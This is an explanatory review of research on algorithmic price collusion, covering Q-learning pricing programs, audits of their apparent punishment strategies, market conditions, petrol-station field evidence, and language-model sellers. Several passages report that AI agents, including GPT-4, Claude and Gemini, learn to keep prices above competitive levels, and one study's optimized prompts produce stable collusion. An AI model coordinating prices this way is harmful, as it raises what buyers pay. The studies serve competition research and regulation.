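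Programs that explore independently may still have correlated experience, because most of their moves are not exploratory. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two Q-learners without memory. Each has two dollars and can keep them or put them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, each earns $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. If only one contributes, it gets $1.80 and the other $3.80. Each program explores in 10 per cent of periods, choosing either action with equal probability, so it takes its preferred action 95 per cent of the time.

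While both programs usually contribute, contributing earns 0.95 × 3.6 + 0.05 × 1.8 = 3.51 on average and keeping the money earns 3.71. While both usually keep it, contributing earns 1.89 and keeping earns 2.09. Keeping earns 0.20 more in both phases. But a program does not compare the two actions within one phase, because it updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action.

During a contributing phase, the estimate for keeping rises slowly, since the program tries it only 5 per cent of the time. When it overtakes the estimate for contributing, one program starts to keep its money. The other soon follows, because contributing alone pays badly. Both programs then keep their money in nearly every period, so the estimate for keeping falls quickly towards 2.09. The estimate for contributing hardly changes, so it still reflects the contributing phase and is soon the higher of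 the two again. Both programs then go back to contributing.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. With these numbers, their formula implies that the programs spend about 99 per cent of the time in the contributing phase. Coupling can occur only when the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 67 per cent for g = 1.8 and 18 per cent for g = 1.2. Even below that rate, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection. The proof assumes that both programs start with the same estimates. If they start with different ones, the system can behave chaotically, though Banchio and Mantegazza find that it stays near a similar point. They also show that coupling can lead two bidders in an online auction to divide the keywords between them, so coupled programs need not end up doing the same thing.

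This seems to contradict the result that constant random exploration ends in competition, partly because the definitions differ. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan count players as having learned to collude only if both prefer the high price in every period after some date, which excludes cycles. Their bandits also average over their whole history, whereas a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gives older experience less and less weight, so its estimates can keep swinging.

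Coupling also appeared in the market of Calvano and colleagues. In one robustness check they gave every cell of both programs' tables the same large starting value and switched random exploration off. The programs still tried different prices, because the estimate for a price falls once a program charges it. The pair learned to collude almost perfectly. As in the example of the identical drones, two programs with the same table, no randomness and the same rule for breaking ties should always charge the same price, and among matching prices the monopoly price earns the most. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that Calvano and colleagues later classed high prices from optimistic starting values as spurious.

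In the main experiment, the two programs instead explore independently for about a million periods. Programs without memory made only modest gains in that market, so this simple coupling probably does not explain most of the profit gain of 0.85. It may still help the programs reach the high price initially, since both have to find it at about the same time.

In the experiment, both firms use the same algorithm, settings and price list, and start at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues object in the published version of their paper (2026) that real competitors could hardly achieve such synchrony without an explicit cartel agreement.

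### A price rise sets off the same price war

If prices drop after a forced cut because the programs are punishing the cut, a forced price rise should not cause the same drop. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) reports that price rises also set off aggressive price wars. It also reports that programs can settle on outcomes worse than the one-shot equilibrium and then penalise departures from those outcomes. In the replication in *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), when researchers forced one program's price up for a period, its rival cut its own price, although the rival would have gained customers by doing nothing.

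Den Boer and colleagues had already shown that non-collusive strategies can produce the same drop and return in prices, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify a reward-punishment scheme.

In their 2026 audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested all these objections on a single set of programs. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano and colleagues' market for two million periods each, then froze the policies. The forced price cut had the same effect as before. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both prices returned to their earlier levels.

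They then forced one program's price up to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and both prices then returned in the same way. This weakens the argument from overshooting, because prices fell sharply even though there was no undercutting to punish. It does not rule out retaliation, because a rule that responds to any departure from the usual price, up or down, can be part of an equilibrium, as Epivent and Lambin and the 2026 audit both acknowledge. But nobody has documented human cartels that punish their members for charging more.

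The return to high prices was even less informative. A program can be in only 225 situations, and two frozen policies lead from each one to exactly one next situation. Prices must therefore settle into an attractor, which is either a constant pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, or 89 per cent, all 225 situations led to a single attractor, so prices return to it after any disturbance.

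To see how much of this comes from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled tables with random numbers and gave them the same test. The random pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, after 14 periods on average. The trained pairs returned in 99 per cent of trials, after about 5 periods. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, and it makes the price they return to high, but pairs often return without it.

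Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same feature. In 92 per cent of their sessions, every situation led back to the long-run prices, and they took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption. A single attractor is consistent with both readings. Two Pavlov players in a two-price market also have one, and they do deter price cuts if δ is high enough. So a single attractor means that the return to high prices is not evidence of punishment, but it doesn't show that punishment is absent.

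Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested the trained programs against an opponent that really punishes undercutting. It charged a cooperative price until the program undercut it, and the competitive price from then on. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 (77 per cent) undercut it within four periods and never returned to cooperation. The programs' average collusion index was 0.155 against nine scripted opponents, compared with 0.67 with their own partners.

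The test was hard because the programs had never met these opponents and could no longer learn. It shows that they have no general understanding of punishment, but not that their own partners fail to deter them. The size of the table does not explain this lack of understanding, because the researchers wrote two punishing strategies by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, that fit in a table of the same size.

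### A profitable plan that neither program tries

The retaliation account depends on the partner's response making deviation unprofitable. For a single-period price cut, the 2026 audit agrees with the original study. On average, after discounting, the program forced to cut its price gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards. The cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

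A program could also do more than cut its price once and then return to its usual policy. Because the partner's policy is frozen, its reaction to every possible price is known in advance, so a standard method called dynamic programming can compute the best possible plan against it, even if that plan deviates for many periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for all 2,048 programs. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average and by 94 per cent at most. Only 124 programs were already playing a best reply, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

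If a program earns about 0.32 per period, as in the original study, a gain of 17.5 per cent raises that to about 0.38, which is more than the 0.337 each firm would earn under full monopoly. This suggests that the deviating program repeatedly takes customers from a partner that keeps returning to a high price.

These figures seem to contradict the original finding that programs fell short of the best reply by only 0.2 per cent and that about half of the sessions were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies measured different things. On their reading, the earlier calculation measures what a program would gain by changing one move in a situation it actually visits, then continuing as usual. A price cut that loses money in this test can still be the first step of a profitable plan, because it leads to unvisited situations where the program's usual policy performs badly.

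Calvano and colleagues may have calculated the value of a fixed policy. They describe solving a system of linear equations, which is how one values a fixed policy, whereas finding the best reply to a rival's policy is not a linear problem. But they also describe the result as a best reply. Running both calculations on the same pairs of algorithms would settle which one they used.

Neither program finds the better plan because, as exploration fades, both spend nearly all their time in a few situations. Their estimates for the rest come from a handful of early visits, when the rival was still behaving largely at random. The decline in exploration that lets high prices settle therefore also prevents the programs from gaining experience that could disrupt those prices. If this explanation is right, a longer list of prices should weaken coordination, because the same amount of exploration has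 to cover more situations. In the audit, the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the pairs are in something like a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each program's estimates are correct for the situations that occur and are never tested in others. They offer this as an interpretation and have not proved it.

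They trained each pair for a fixed two million periods and restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods, while Calvano and colleagues let each session run until the policies were stable. As a check, they trained five more pairs with Calvano and colleagues' procedure. The pattern of results was the same, but the average gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to show how much the gain would shrink with more careful training.

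The audit also covers only programs that store their estimates in a table, with one demand function and one discount factor. Neural networks might learn something closer to a real threat. The punishments that Frick's networks learned, described above, deterred one-period price cuts, but the table-based programs also pass that weaker test.

### Separating the pair

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, were the first to rematch trained programs with learning switched off. In a version of the market with 20 prices, they paired programs from separate training sessions that differed only in their random numbers. The high prices vanished and did not come back with further play. They describe this as overfitting, because each program had adapted to the quirks of one particular rival. When they restricted each program to reacting only to its own last price, the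 high prices survived the change of partner.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matchings of the programs from their 1,024 pairs. The average collusion index fell by 80 per cent, from 0.669 to 0.134. It reached only 0.138 when the two programs had charged the same price with their old partners, so differences in price level don't explain the fall. The new partners lacked a shared set of reactions that would lead them back to that price.

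This is strong evidence against the idea that each program has its own collusive strategy. It is weaker evidence against retaliation, because a punishment can work within one pair but not on a program from outside it. The gain from the best plan is stronger evidence against retaliation, because it concerns programs facing their own partners.

Calvano and colleagues had also rematched their programs, but with learning still on and exploration off. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, which they took to mean that coordination is almost completely specific to the pair. The gain then rose again, and the new pairs settled at a level somewhat below the old one in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Turning exploration back on restored the original level. They concluded that training in advance may be of some use after all.

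Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reply that the policies carry no coordination into the new pairing, and that the programs have to learn it again at live prices. The recovery takes tens of thousands of periods, or several years if each period lasts an hour.

The speed of the recovery is also difficult to interpret. The original sessions took a long time largely because they could not settle until random exploration had faded, whereas the rematched programs did not explore. The rematched programs also began with high estimates for prices that had worked with their old partners. In the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, optimistic estimates like these lift the players out of mutual defection, so old training may help a new pair recover even if neither program has learned anything about how to collude.

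## Conditions that strengthen or break the coordination

The two programs settled on high prices in a market that made coordination easy, with equal costs, constant demand and a short price list. Most changes to the market lower those prices only partway, while some changes to the learning rule eliminate the high prices altogether.

### Changes to the market

Collusion usually gets harder as firms are added, because each firm gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and can take customers from more rivals by undercutting. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the average profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two firms to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Part of this fall comes from the learning rule. Each program's table grew from 3,375 cells with two firms to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, but exploration faded at the same speed, so the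 programs visited each cell far less often. When three programs explored for longer, the gain rose to about 75 per cent. In early laboratory experiments, groups of three human sellers rarely colluded and groups of four almost never did, although some later experiments found more collusion.

Unequal costs should also make coordination harder, because the firms have to find both a price level and a way to divide the profit. When Calvano and colleagues kept one firm's cost at 1 and lowered the other's, the profit gain fell to 76 per cent at a cost of 0.5 and to 71 per cent at 0.25. Joint profit would be highest if the lower-cost firm served most of the customers, but it cannot compensate its rival for giving them up. The programs settled on prices that gave the higher-cost firm a disproportionate share of the gain, which kept total profit below its maximum.

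Random demand had a modest effect. In each period the weight of buying nothing, normally 1, took one of three equally likely values, and the programs set their prices before observing it. The gain was 80 per cent with weights of 0.55, 1 and 1.82, and 70 per cent with weights of 0.37, 1 and 2.72.

The profit gain fell most, to below 60 per cent, when one firm entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The programs played best replies to each other in fewer than 10 per cent of sessions, compared with about half in the main experiment. Punishments were mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Each program had to learn how to price with and without the extra rival, so its table was larger and its experience less consistent.

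Calvano and colleagues tested these changes one at a time, so the effect of combining them is unknown. They also did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs that its rival cannot see. Such changes could weaken coordination more, because the rival cannot tell whether a price cut reflects lower costs or an attempt to take its customers. Gonzalo Ballestero studied a related case by adding random production costs to Klein's alternating-move market. Profits stayed above the competitive level, but steady high prices became harder to reach as costs became more uncertain, and eventually only price wars remained.

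Researchers agree that a finer price list weakens coordination but disagree on how much. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices. The 2026 audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a much steeper decline. Its collusion index was 0.33 with 50 prices, which would correspond to a profit gain of about 50 per cent if both firms charged the same price. The studies' different measures therefore explain only part of the gap, and differences in training may explain some of the rest.

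### Noisy information

In these experiments every program saw its rival's last price. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai studied firms that do not see it, in *Algorithmic collusion*, which shares its main title with the 2021 review mentioned earlier. Each firm experiments with its own price and estimates its sales from that price alone. Its true sales also depend on the rival's price:

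sales = α − β × own price + γ × rival's price + random error

Suppose that α is 10, β is 2, γ is 1 and production costs nothing. If the two firms' prices vary independently, each firm correctly learns that raising its price by 1 loses 2 sales, and both end up at the competitive price of 3.33. If their prices always move together, raising the price by 1 appears to lose only 1 sale, because the rival's simultaneous increase sends some customers back. Each firm then believes that its sales are 10 minus its price, and it charges 5, the price a single owner of both firms would choose.

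Hansen, Misra and Pai find that long-run prices depend on how informative the firms' price experiments are. Prices are competitive when random error is much larger than the effect of a price change. When the error is small, prices rise above the competitive level and can reach the monopoly level. This fits the coupling described above, because two firms that follow the same procedure see similar results when there is little noise, and so change their prices in step. More noise makes their experiments diverge.

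*Too Noisy to Collude?* (Zhang, 2025) suggests that regulators could discourage collusion by lowering the quality of the data that pricing algorithms receive, before high prices emerge. The paper is a preliminary draft, and other work suggests that noise does not always restore competition. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market in which learning programs trade on private information. The programs earn more if they all trade cautiously, because aggressive trading reveals what they know. When there was little random trading and most other investors were insensitive to information, the programs learned price-trigger strategies, in which certain market prices set off aggressive trading. Under other conditions, including more random trading, they still earned collusive profits, but because of a bias in how they learned.

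### What a program learns from each period

A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) call this asynchronous learning and compare it with synchronous learning, in which the program also calculates what its other prices would have earned and updates those estimates.

In the profit table for the two-firm market, both firms earn 0.337 when they charge 1.925. An asynchronous learner records only that profit. A synchronous learner also records that 1.66 would have earned 0.412, so its estimate for undercutting rises even if it never undercuts. Once both firms charge 1.66, it records that 1.473 would have earned 0.297 instead of 0.292, and the price falls again. Simple coupling therefore fails under synchronous learning, because each firm's estimates include the gain from undercutting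 even when the firms' experience is matched.

The working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* limits this result to programs that give no weight to future profits. For such programs, synchronous learning leads to competitive prices, while asynchronous learning can lead to prices close to the monopoly level. A program that values future profits would also have to work out how its rival would have responded to a different price, which it cannot learn from a single period's sales. Synchronous learning is also difficult in practice because the firm has to estimate its sales at prices it did not charge. Asker and colleagues also found that adding simple economic reasoning to the asynchronous programs changed their prices substantially.

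Coordination also depends on what the programs observe. In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023), firms choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on total output and chance. Possnig proves that the programs' long-run behaviour corresponds to the stable rest points of a differential equation. The system returns to a stable rest point after a small disturbance, and programs never settle on an unstable one.

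If the programs see only last period's market price, the competitive outcome can be stable, depending on the firms' profits. Possnig constructs a richer signal that summarises past play as one of two states. With this signal, the competitive outcome can become unstable, while an equilibrium with low output in one state and high output as punishment in the other is stable. In his simulation, programs that started near the competitive outcome moved towards the collusive one.

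Calvano's programs reach high prices even though they also observe only the last period. They observe each firm's price exactly, whereas a single random market price does not reveal which firm increased its output. Programs can therefore get enough information to coordinate without a longer history.

Neural networks learn faster than tables, but less reliably. Frick's networks had an average profit gain of only about 30 per cent, below the 40 per cent that firms would have gained by picking prices at random, and about one run in ten exceeded 50 per cent. The strategies were still not random, since some punished price cuts. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, which reached gains above 80 per cent in around 5,000 periods but charged high prices whatever its rival did. A rival could easily exploit such a program, so its owner would have good reason to replace it.

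### Learners that cannot sustain high prices

The strongest result against collusion is Noam Nisan and Emmanuel Zerah's proof in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*. An action is empirically dominated if another action would have earned more in nearly every round so far. A domination-avoiding agent learns to almost never use dominated actions.

If two agents of this kind set prices, they stop charging high prices one after another. In the table of three prices, 1.66 earns more than 1.925 whatever the rival charges, so both agents stop charging 1.925. The price 1.66 earns more than 1.473 only against a rival charging 1.925, so they then stop charging 1.66 too. Nisan and Zerah prove that the same thing happens with any finely spaced list of prices in the two-firm market. In the long run, both agents almost always charge within two price steps of the competitive price. With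 Calvano's 15 prices, this means no more than about 1.55.

The result covers many standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have performed well. It also covers agents with a finite memory that run a separate copy of such an algorithm for each situation, so memory alone is not enough to sustain high prices. The theorem does not cover Q-learning, because Q-learning counts future profits and can keep choosing a price that earns less today if it estimates that the alternative leads to worse situations later. The deterministic bandit algorithms that become coupled cannot be domination-avoiding either, since they keep holding back when pushing in would have earned more every time.

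A weaker and more common guarantee, that an agent's average external regret shrinks to zero, does not prevent collusion. External regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what its best single fixed action would have earned over the same history. Nisan and Zerah prove that, in a version of the market where every customer must buy, some agents with this guarantee can still reach arbitrarily high prices. This can happen because two agents can vary their prices together so that no single fixed price would have done better.

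Even programs that are certain to end up competitive can keep prices high for a while. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), each firm chooses how fast its program learns in a pricing game structured as a prisoner's dilemma. The programs always end at the low price, but the firms care about the profits they earn before then.

In an example from Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, a firm gains 1 by charging the low price if its rival's price is high, and 2 if its rival's price is low. If firm A's program lowers its price sooner, firm B's incentive to follow grows from 1 towards 2, so B's program also lowers its price faster, which hurts A. When B's learning speed is 1 and both firms start with a 90 per cent chance of charging the high price, A earns most with a learning speed of about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that under certain further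 conditions both firms moderate their learning speeds in equilibrium.

In the two-price version of Calvano's market, pricing low likewise gains more against a low-priced rival (0.105) than against a high-priced one (0.031). The patrol drones have the opposite pattern, since pushing in gains 2 against a drone that holds back and 1 against one that pushes in. In this model, each side would therefore want its software to learn as fast as possible.

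### When firms choose their programs

In most of these experiments, both firms use the same algorithm and the two programs train together. A real firm would choose its program knowing that its rival is also choosing one. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) model this choice as a separate game in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*.

They first trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs, which produced 1,000 policies. They then measured how much each policy earned with its training partner and how much it earned against an opponent that exploited it as well as possible. This gave three groups of policies:

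- competitive policies, which colluded little even with their partners;
- exploitable colluders, which did well with their partners but badly against the exploiting opponent;
- robust colluders, which did well against both.

Each firm chooses either a group and a learning rate or a program that starts from scratch. Two policies that did not train together then play 10,000 rounds while they continue to learn, and profits count from the first round. If prices change every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take about three months. Luo and colleagues calculated the average profit for every combination of choices and looked for Nash equilibria in the resulting table.

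When both firms had a cost of 1, prices stayed high. In one equilibrium, both firms chose a fast-learning policy that colluded but could be exploited, and the profit gain was about 70 per cent. Fast learning limits the damage from exploitation because the policy changes quickly. In another equilibrium, the firms chose at random among three options, and the profit gain was around 50 per cent. When both firms had a cost of 0.8, the gain from undercutting was larger, the firms chose more defensive policies and collusion declined. The firms also moved towards robust policies when the contest was shortened to 3,000 rounds.

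High prices did not last when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. The low-cost firm mostly chose a competitive policy and hardly changed it, since it had more to gain from competing. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 76 per cent with a much larger cost difference, but they did not let the low-cost firm choose a competitive program.

Co-training removes this choice, so neither program has to perform well against a rival that its owner did not expect. When Luo and colleagues paired policies that had trained together, the gain exceeded 80 per cent with little or no further learning. They suggest that regulators could use this pattern to detect prior coordination. Their set-up also has limits, because each firm knows its rival's cost and both choose from the same menu of policies.

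### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without the long period of trial and error that Q-learning needs. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer began this line of research in 2024 with a study that Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes as the closest predecessor of his own. They put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of both firms in Calvano's market for 300 periods and told it to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw recent prices and profits and could leave itself short notes. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended on apparently harmless changes in the wording of the instructions. The agents' notes included concerns about price wars.

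Lee tested 11 combinations of models from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek in a market with four firms, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. When all four firms used the same model, the average profit gain was 79 per cent for Claude, 72 per cent for Gemini, 24 per cent for DeepSeek and −15 per cent for GPT. The GPT agents usually raised prices so far above the monopoly level that customers left. Buyers in that market paid more than they would have under successful collusion, so a low profit gain does not always mean competition.

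The gain averaged 31 per cent across all mixed markets and 40 per cent across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It varied more with the combination of models. The gain was 92 per cent with two Gemini and two Claude agents, but only 2 per cent in a market with one agent of each kind. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the individual mixing effects was statistically significant.

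High starting prices partly explain the pattern. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05, and prices then fell until the agents stopped adjusting. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude 18 per cent. These agents kept prices high mostly by not reacting to undercuts, which left the higher-priced firm open to exploitation. In mixed markets, Gemini did the most to keep prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek.

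Lee used each provider's cheapest model with reasoning set to its lowest level, so stronger models may behave differently. He also reviews another 2026 study, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but instructions not to collude did not.

Firms may also use software to improve a model's instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two agents the same instructions. After each round of simulated markets, a second model revised these instructions using the records of both firms. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each firm's profit was closer to its monopoly profit, though total profit did not change significantly. The new instructions told the agents to keep a stable gap between their prices and avoid charging the same price. These instructions also worked in markets that the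 second model had not seen.

Written advice like this can apply to any market, whereas a Q-learner's policy works mainly with the partner it trained with. But the two firms shared the advice, and the model that wrote it had access to both firms' private records. The firms were therefore more like competitors sharing a pricing consultant than independent learners, so the result doesn't show that firms improving their instructions separately would reach the same stability.

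### Transfer to an electricity market

High profits can also come from the structure of a market. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, August 2026) simulates four power generators that repeatedly submit price offers to a grid operator. Buyers need a fixed amount of electricity whatever it costs. The generators learn with neural networks and see the resulting prices, but not their rivals' offers.

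Seredyński and Tsaousoglou created 18 scenarios by varying demand, cost differences and whether power lines had limited capacity. Prices were only modestly above the competitive level when line capacity was unlimited, but much higher when it was limited, because congestion keeps out cheaper power from elsewhere and lets a generator charge more without its rivals' cooperation.

To separate this effect from tacit collusion, they applied three tests to three of the scenarios:

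- They forced one generator to pursue its best immediate profit and checked whether the others lowered their offers in response and later raised them again.
- They retrained the programs with very little memory or concern for the future.
- They let the generators take turns switching to their best immediate reply, and checked whether profits first rose and then fell below the learned level.

Two scenarios with low demand met the criteria for collusion. In the third, with medium demand, the generators did not punish the deviation, and it stayed profitable. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices there to the market's structure.

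The results of the second test are mixed even in the two low-demand scenarios. The retrained programs did not consistently lower their offers, so the limited lines could account for much of the high price. But the programs no longer punished deviations, which the researchers counted as support for collusion. The researchers also did not test what happens when a generator is forced to cut its offer below its best immediate reply or raise it above its usual level. In Calvano's market, a forced price rise set off the same price war as a cut, which weakened the case for punishment there.

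Two features of the design also limit how far the results apply to real markets. The researchers chose the three scenarios because they looked suspicious, so the two-out-of-three result does not show how common collusion is. During training, the part of each program that estimates the value of its actions could use information about all the generators, which real competitors would not share.

### Conditions compared

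In this table, "strong" means a mathematical proof within the stated model, "moderate" means a systematic simulation or several studies that agree, and "weak" means a single narrow study or one whose results have several possible explanations.

| Condition | Effect on high prices or profits | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four firms instead of two | Weaker, but still well above competitive | Moderate; larger tables explain part of the fall |
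| Unequal costs, both firms given the same algorithm | Slightly weaker | Moderate |
| Unequal costs, firms choose their programs | Collusion does not last | Weak; one cost difference tested |
| Random demand | Slightly weaker | Moderate |
| Random entry and exit | Much weaker | Moderate |
| Random production costs | Price wars replace steady high prices when uncertainty is large | Weak |
| Longer list of prices | Weaker | Moderate on direction; the size is disputed |
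| Noisy sales data, rival's price hidden | Competitive when the noise is large | Moderate; high profits survive noise in a simulated financial market |
| Updating actions not taken | Competitive if future profits carry no weight | Moderate; less clear for far-sighted programs |
| Richer information about past play | Can make collusion stable and competition unstable | Strong, for a specially constructed signal |
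| Domination-avoiding learning | Prices end near the competitive level | Strong |
| Firms choose learning speeds | Can prolong high prices before competition sets in | Strong, in a two-price model |
| Neural networks instead of tables | Faster, but lower gains on average | Moderate |
| Language models as sellers | High prices within tens of periods for some models | Moderate; varies with model and wording |
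| Different language models in one market | Depends on the combination | Weak |
| Shared, automatically improved instructions | Steadier prices, similar total profit | Weak; the firms are not independent |
| Limited power-line capacity | Higher prices, partly without coordination | Moderate on price; weak on collusion |

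## Evidence from real markets

Researchers who study real firms cannot freeze a pricing program or pair it with a new rival, and they often do not know which firms use one. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) worked around this last problem in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations that has become the best-known field evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition.

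Since August 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the federal competition authority, which passes the prices on to websites and apps. The rule helps drivers find cheap fuel, but it also lets pricing programs track every rival's price. Assad and colleagues used the records of all stations from January 2016 to December 2018. According to trade publications, pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

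### Finding the stations that switched

Nobody had a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the study by two of the four researchers, describes four markers: the number of price changes per day, the speed of reaction to a rival's price change, the response to changes in the crude oil price, and the response to local weather. For each marker, the researchers tested every week in a long window and picked the week with the clearest break between earlier and later behaviour.

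A break in one marker can have many causes, such as a new manager, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four markers broke within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading. The count depends on the choice of markers. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three markers and classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters.

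Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because stations do not adopt at random. An ambitious new manager might buy the software and also renegotiate costs and improve the shop. If margins then rose, the software would appear to be the cause. Stations with weak competition might also find the software more useful, and in that case high margins would lead to adoption.

The researchers needed an instrument, meaning something that affected whether a station adopted but had no other connection to its margins. They used the decisions of brand headquarters. A brand can subsidise new technology or train its stations to use it, as German brands probably did here and as fuel brands had done with electronic payment. A headquarters decision covering hundreds of stations should not depend on the manager of any one of them. Headquarters did not announce these decisions, so the researchers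 used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in.

This removes the problem of the ambitious manager, but it would not remove the effect of a new pricing strategy that a brand introduced at all its stations along with the software. The 2021 draft partly addresses this with a second instrument, the quality of local broadband, which the software needs. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger.

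### Markets with one, two or three stations

Adopting algorithmic pricing raised a fuel station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 15 per cent on average, according to the published article's figures, which Friberg (2024) gives in *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, a report for the Swedish Competition Authority. An early working paper by Assad and her co-authors had estimated 9 per cent.

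The average combines markets in which adoption had very different effects. The researchers grouped 14,565 stations into local markets by driving time. Of these, 526 had no local competitor, 1,578 were in two-station markets and 2,637 were in three-station markets. Adoption did not change margins at stations with no local competitor. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. The increase was 3.1 cents per litre, or 36 per cent, which implies a starting margin of about 8.6 cents. (The working paper gave 28 per cent for two-station markets.)

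Software can raise profits without affecting competition, for example by predicting demand better or reacting faster to wholesale prices, but this should also help a station with no rivals. Monopolists did not gain, so the gain elsewhere probably came from how the stations competed. This fits the finding that a station gained nothing from the software until its rivals had it too. But only a fifth of stations adopted it, so probably only a small minority of markets had full adoption, and the 36 per cent figure comes from those markets.

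Margins also rose gradually. Friberg reports that the increase reached its full size more than a year after every station in the market had adopted. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after full adoption. The data end in December 2018, about 18 months after most stations adopted, so on either account they cover the full effect only briefly.

Assad and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. But a year is short for the learners described earlier. Calvano's programs would need decades if they set one price per hour. Frick's networks learn faster, but they could settle within a year only if they set a price every ten minutes. Software vendors say they first train their programs on past data, which could shorten the process. The delay could also come from people, who may need a year, for instance, to stop overriding the software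 or to notice that price cuts no longer bring in customers.

### What the price records leave out

The researchers could not see what any program computed. Clark and Ershov note that developers reveal little about their algorithms beyond advertising that they use artificial intelligence and machine learning. No one outside the industry knows which stations shared a supplier, either. Friberg thinks the German stations may well have used mainly rule-based software, in which a programmer specifies how the price should respond to costs and rivals.

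The closest thing to evidence of retaliation is that once all stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to answer a price rise that quickly. Part of this is built into the method, which used reaction speed as one of the markers of adoption. But the method does not build in the difference between cuts and rises, which fits the idea that the algorithms had made undercutting pointless.

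Ordinary competition also produces quick price cuts, because undercutting a rival often brings the highest immediate profit. To show retaliation, one would have to show that the station cut its price further than its own immediate profit justified. That requires sales figures, and the database contains prices and station characteristics but no sales figures. Even in simulation, where researchers could inspect every cell of both programs, a price war after a forced cut did not settle the dispute over the mechanism.

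### A supplier that serves both sides

Rival petrol stations may buy their software from the same company. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, names a2i Systems as a supplier whose program many German stations adopted. Unlike a firm that writes an algorithm for its own use, a developer wants to profit from selling its program and knows that the program will compete against copies of itself.

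In Harrington's model, the developer has no incentive to build in high prices as long as each firm decides independently whether to buy the program. If the program charged more than the competitive price on average, a firm whose rivals used it could earn more by not buying it and charging slightly less. The developer therefore doesn't raise the average price, and instead sells a program whose prices follow demand more closely. Friberg notes that in an earlier, two-firm version of the model, following demand more closely still raises profits at the expense of customers.

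If the firms instead agree to adopt together, the developer in effect manages a cartel. The average price of the adopters then rises with the share of firms that adopt. Harrington proposes this difference as a test for an unlawful agreement. (He discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotel pricing software hired him after he had begun the study.)

The German result, in which margins rise only when all stations adopt, looks more like the coordinated case than the independent one. However, Harrington's model assumes that the developer designs the rule, and programs that learned to coordinate with each other could produce the same result. The test can distinguish joint from separate adoption of a designed program, but not a designed program from one that learns.

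The evidence from apartment rents is mixed. Harrington cites a 2023 study by Calder-Wang and Kim, who found that rents in buildings with pricing software rose more in booms and fell more in busts than rents in other buildings. They also found that where more landlords used such software, rents were higher for both adopters and non-adopters.

### Faster repricing without collusion

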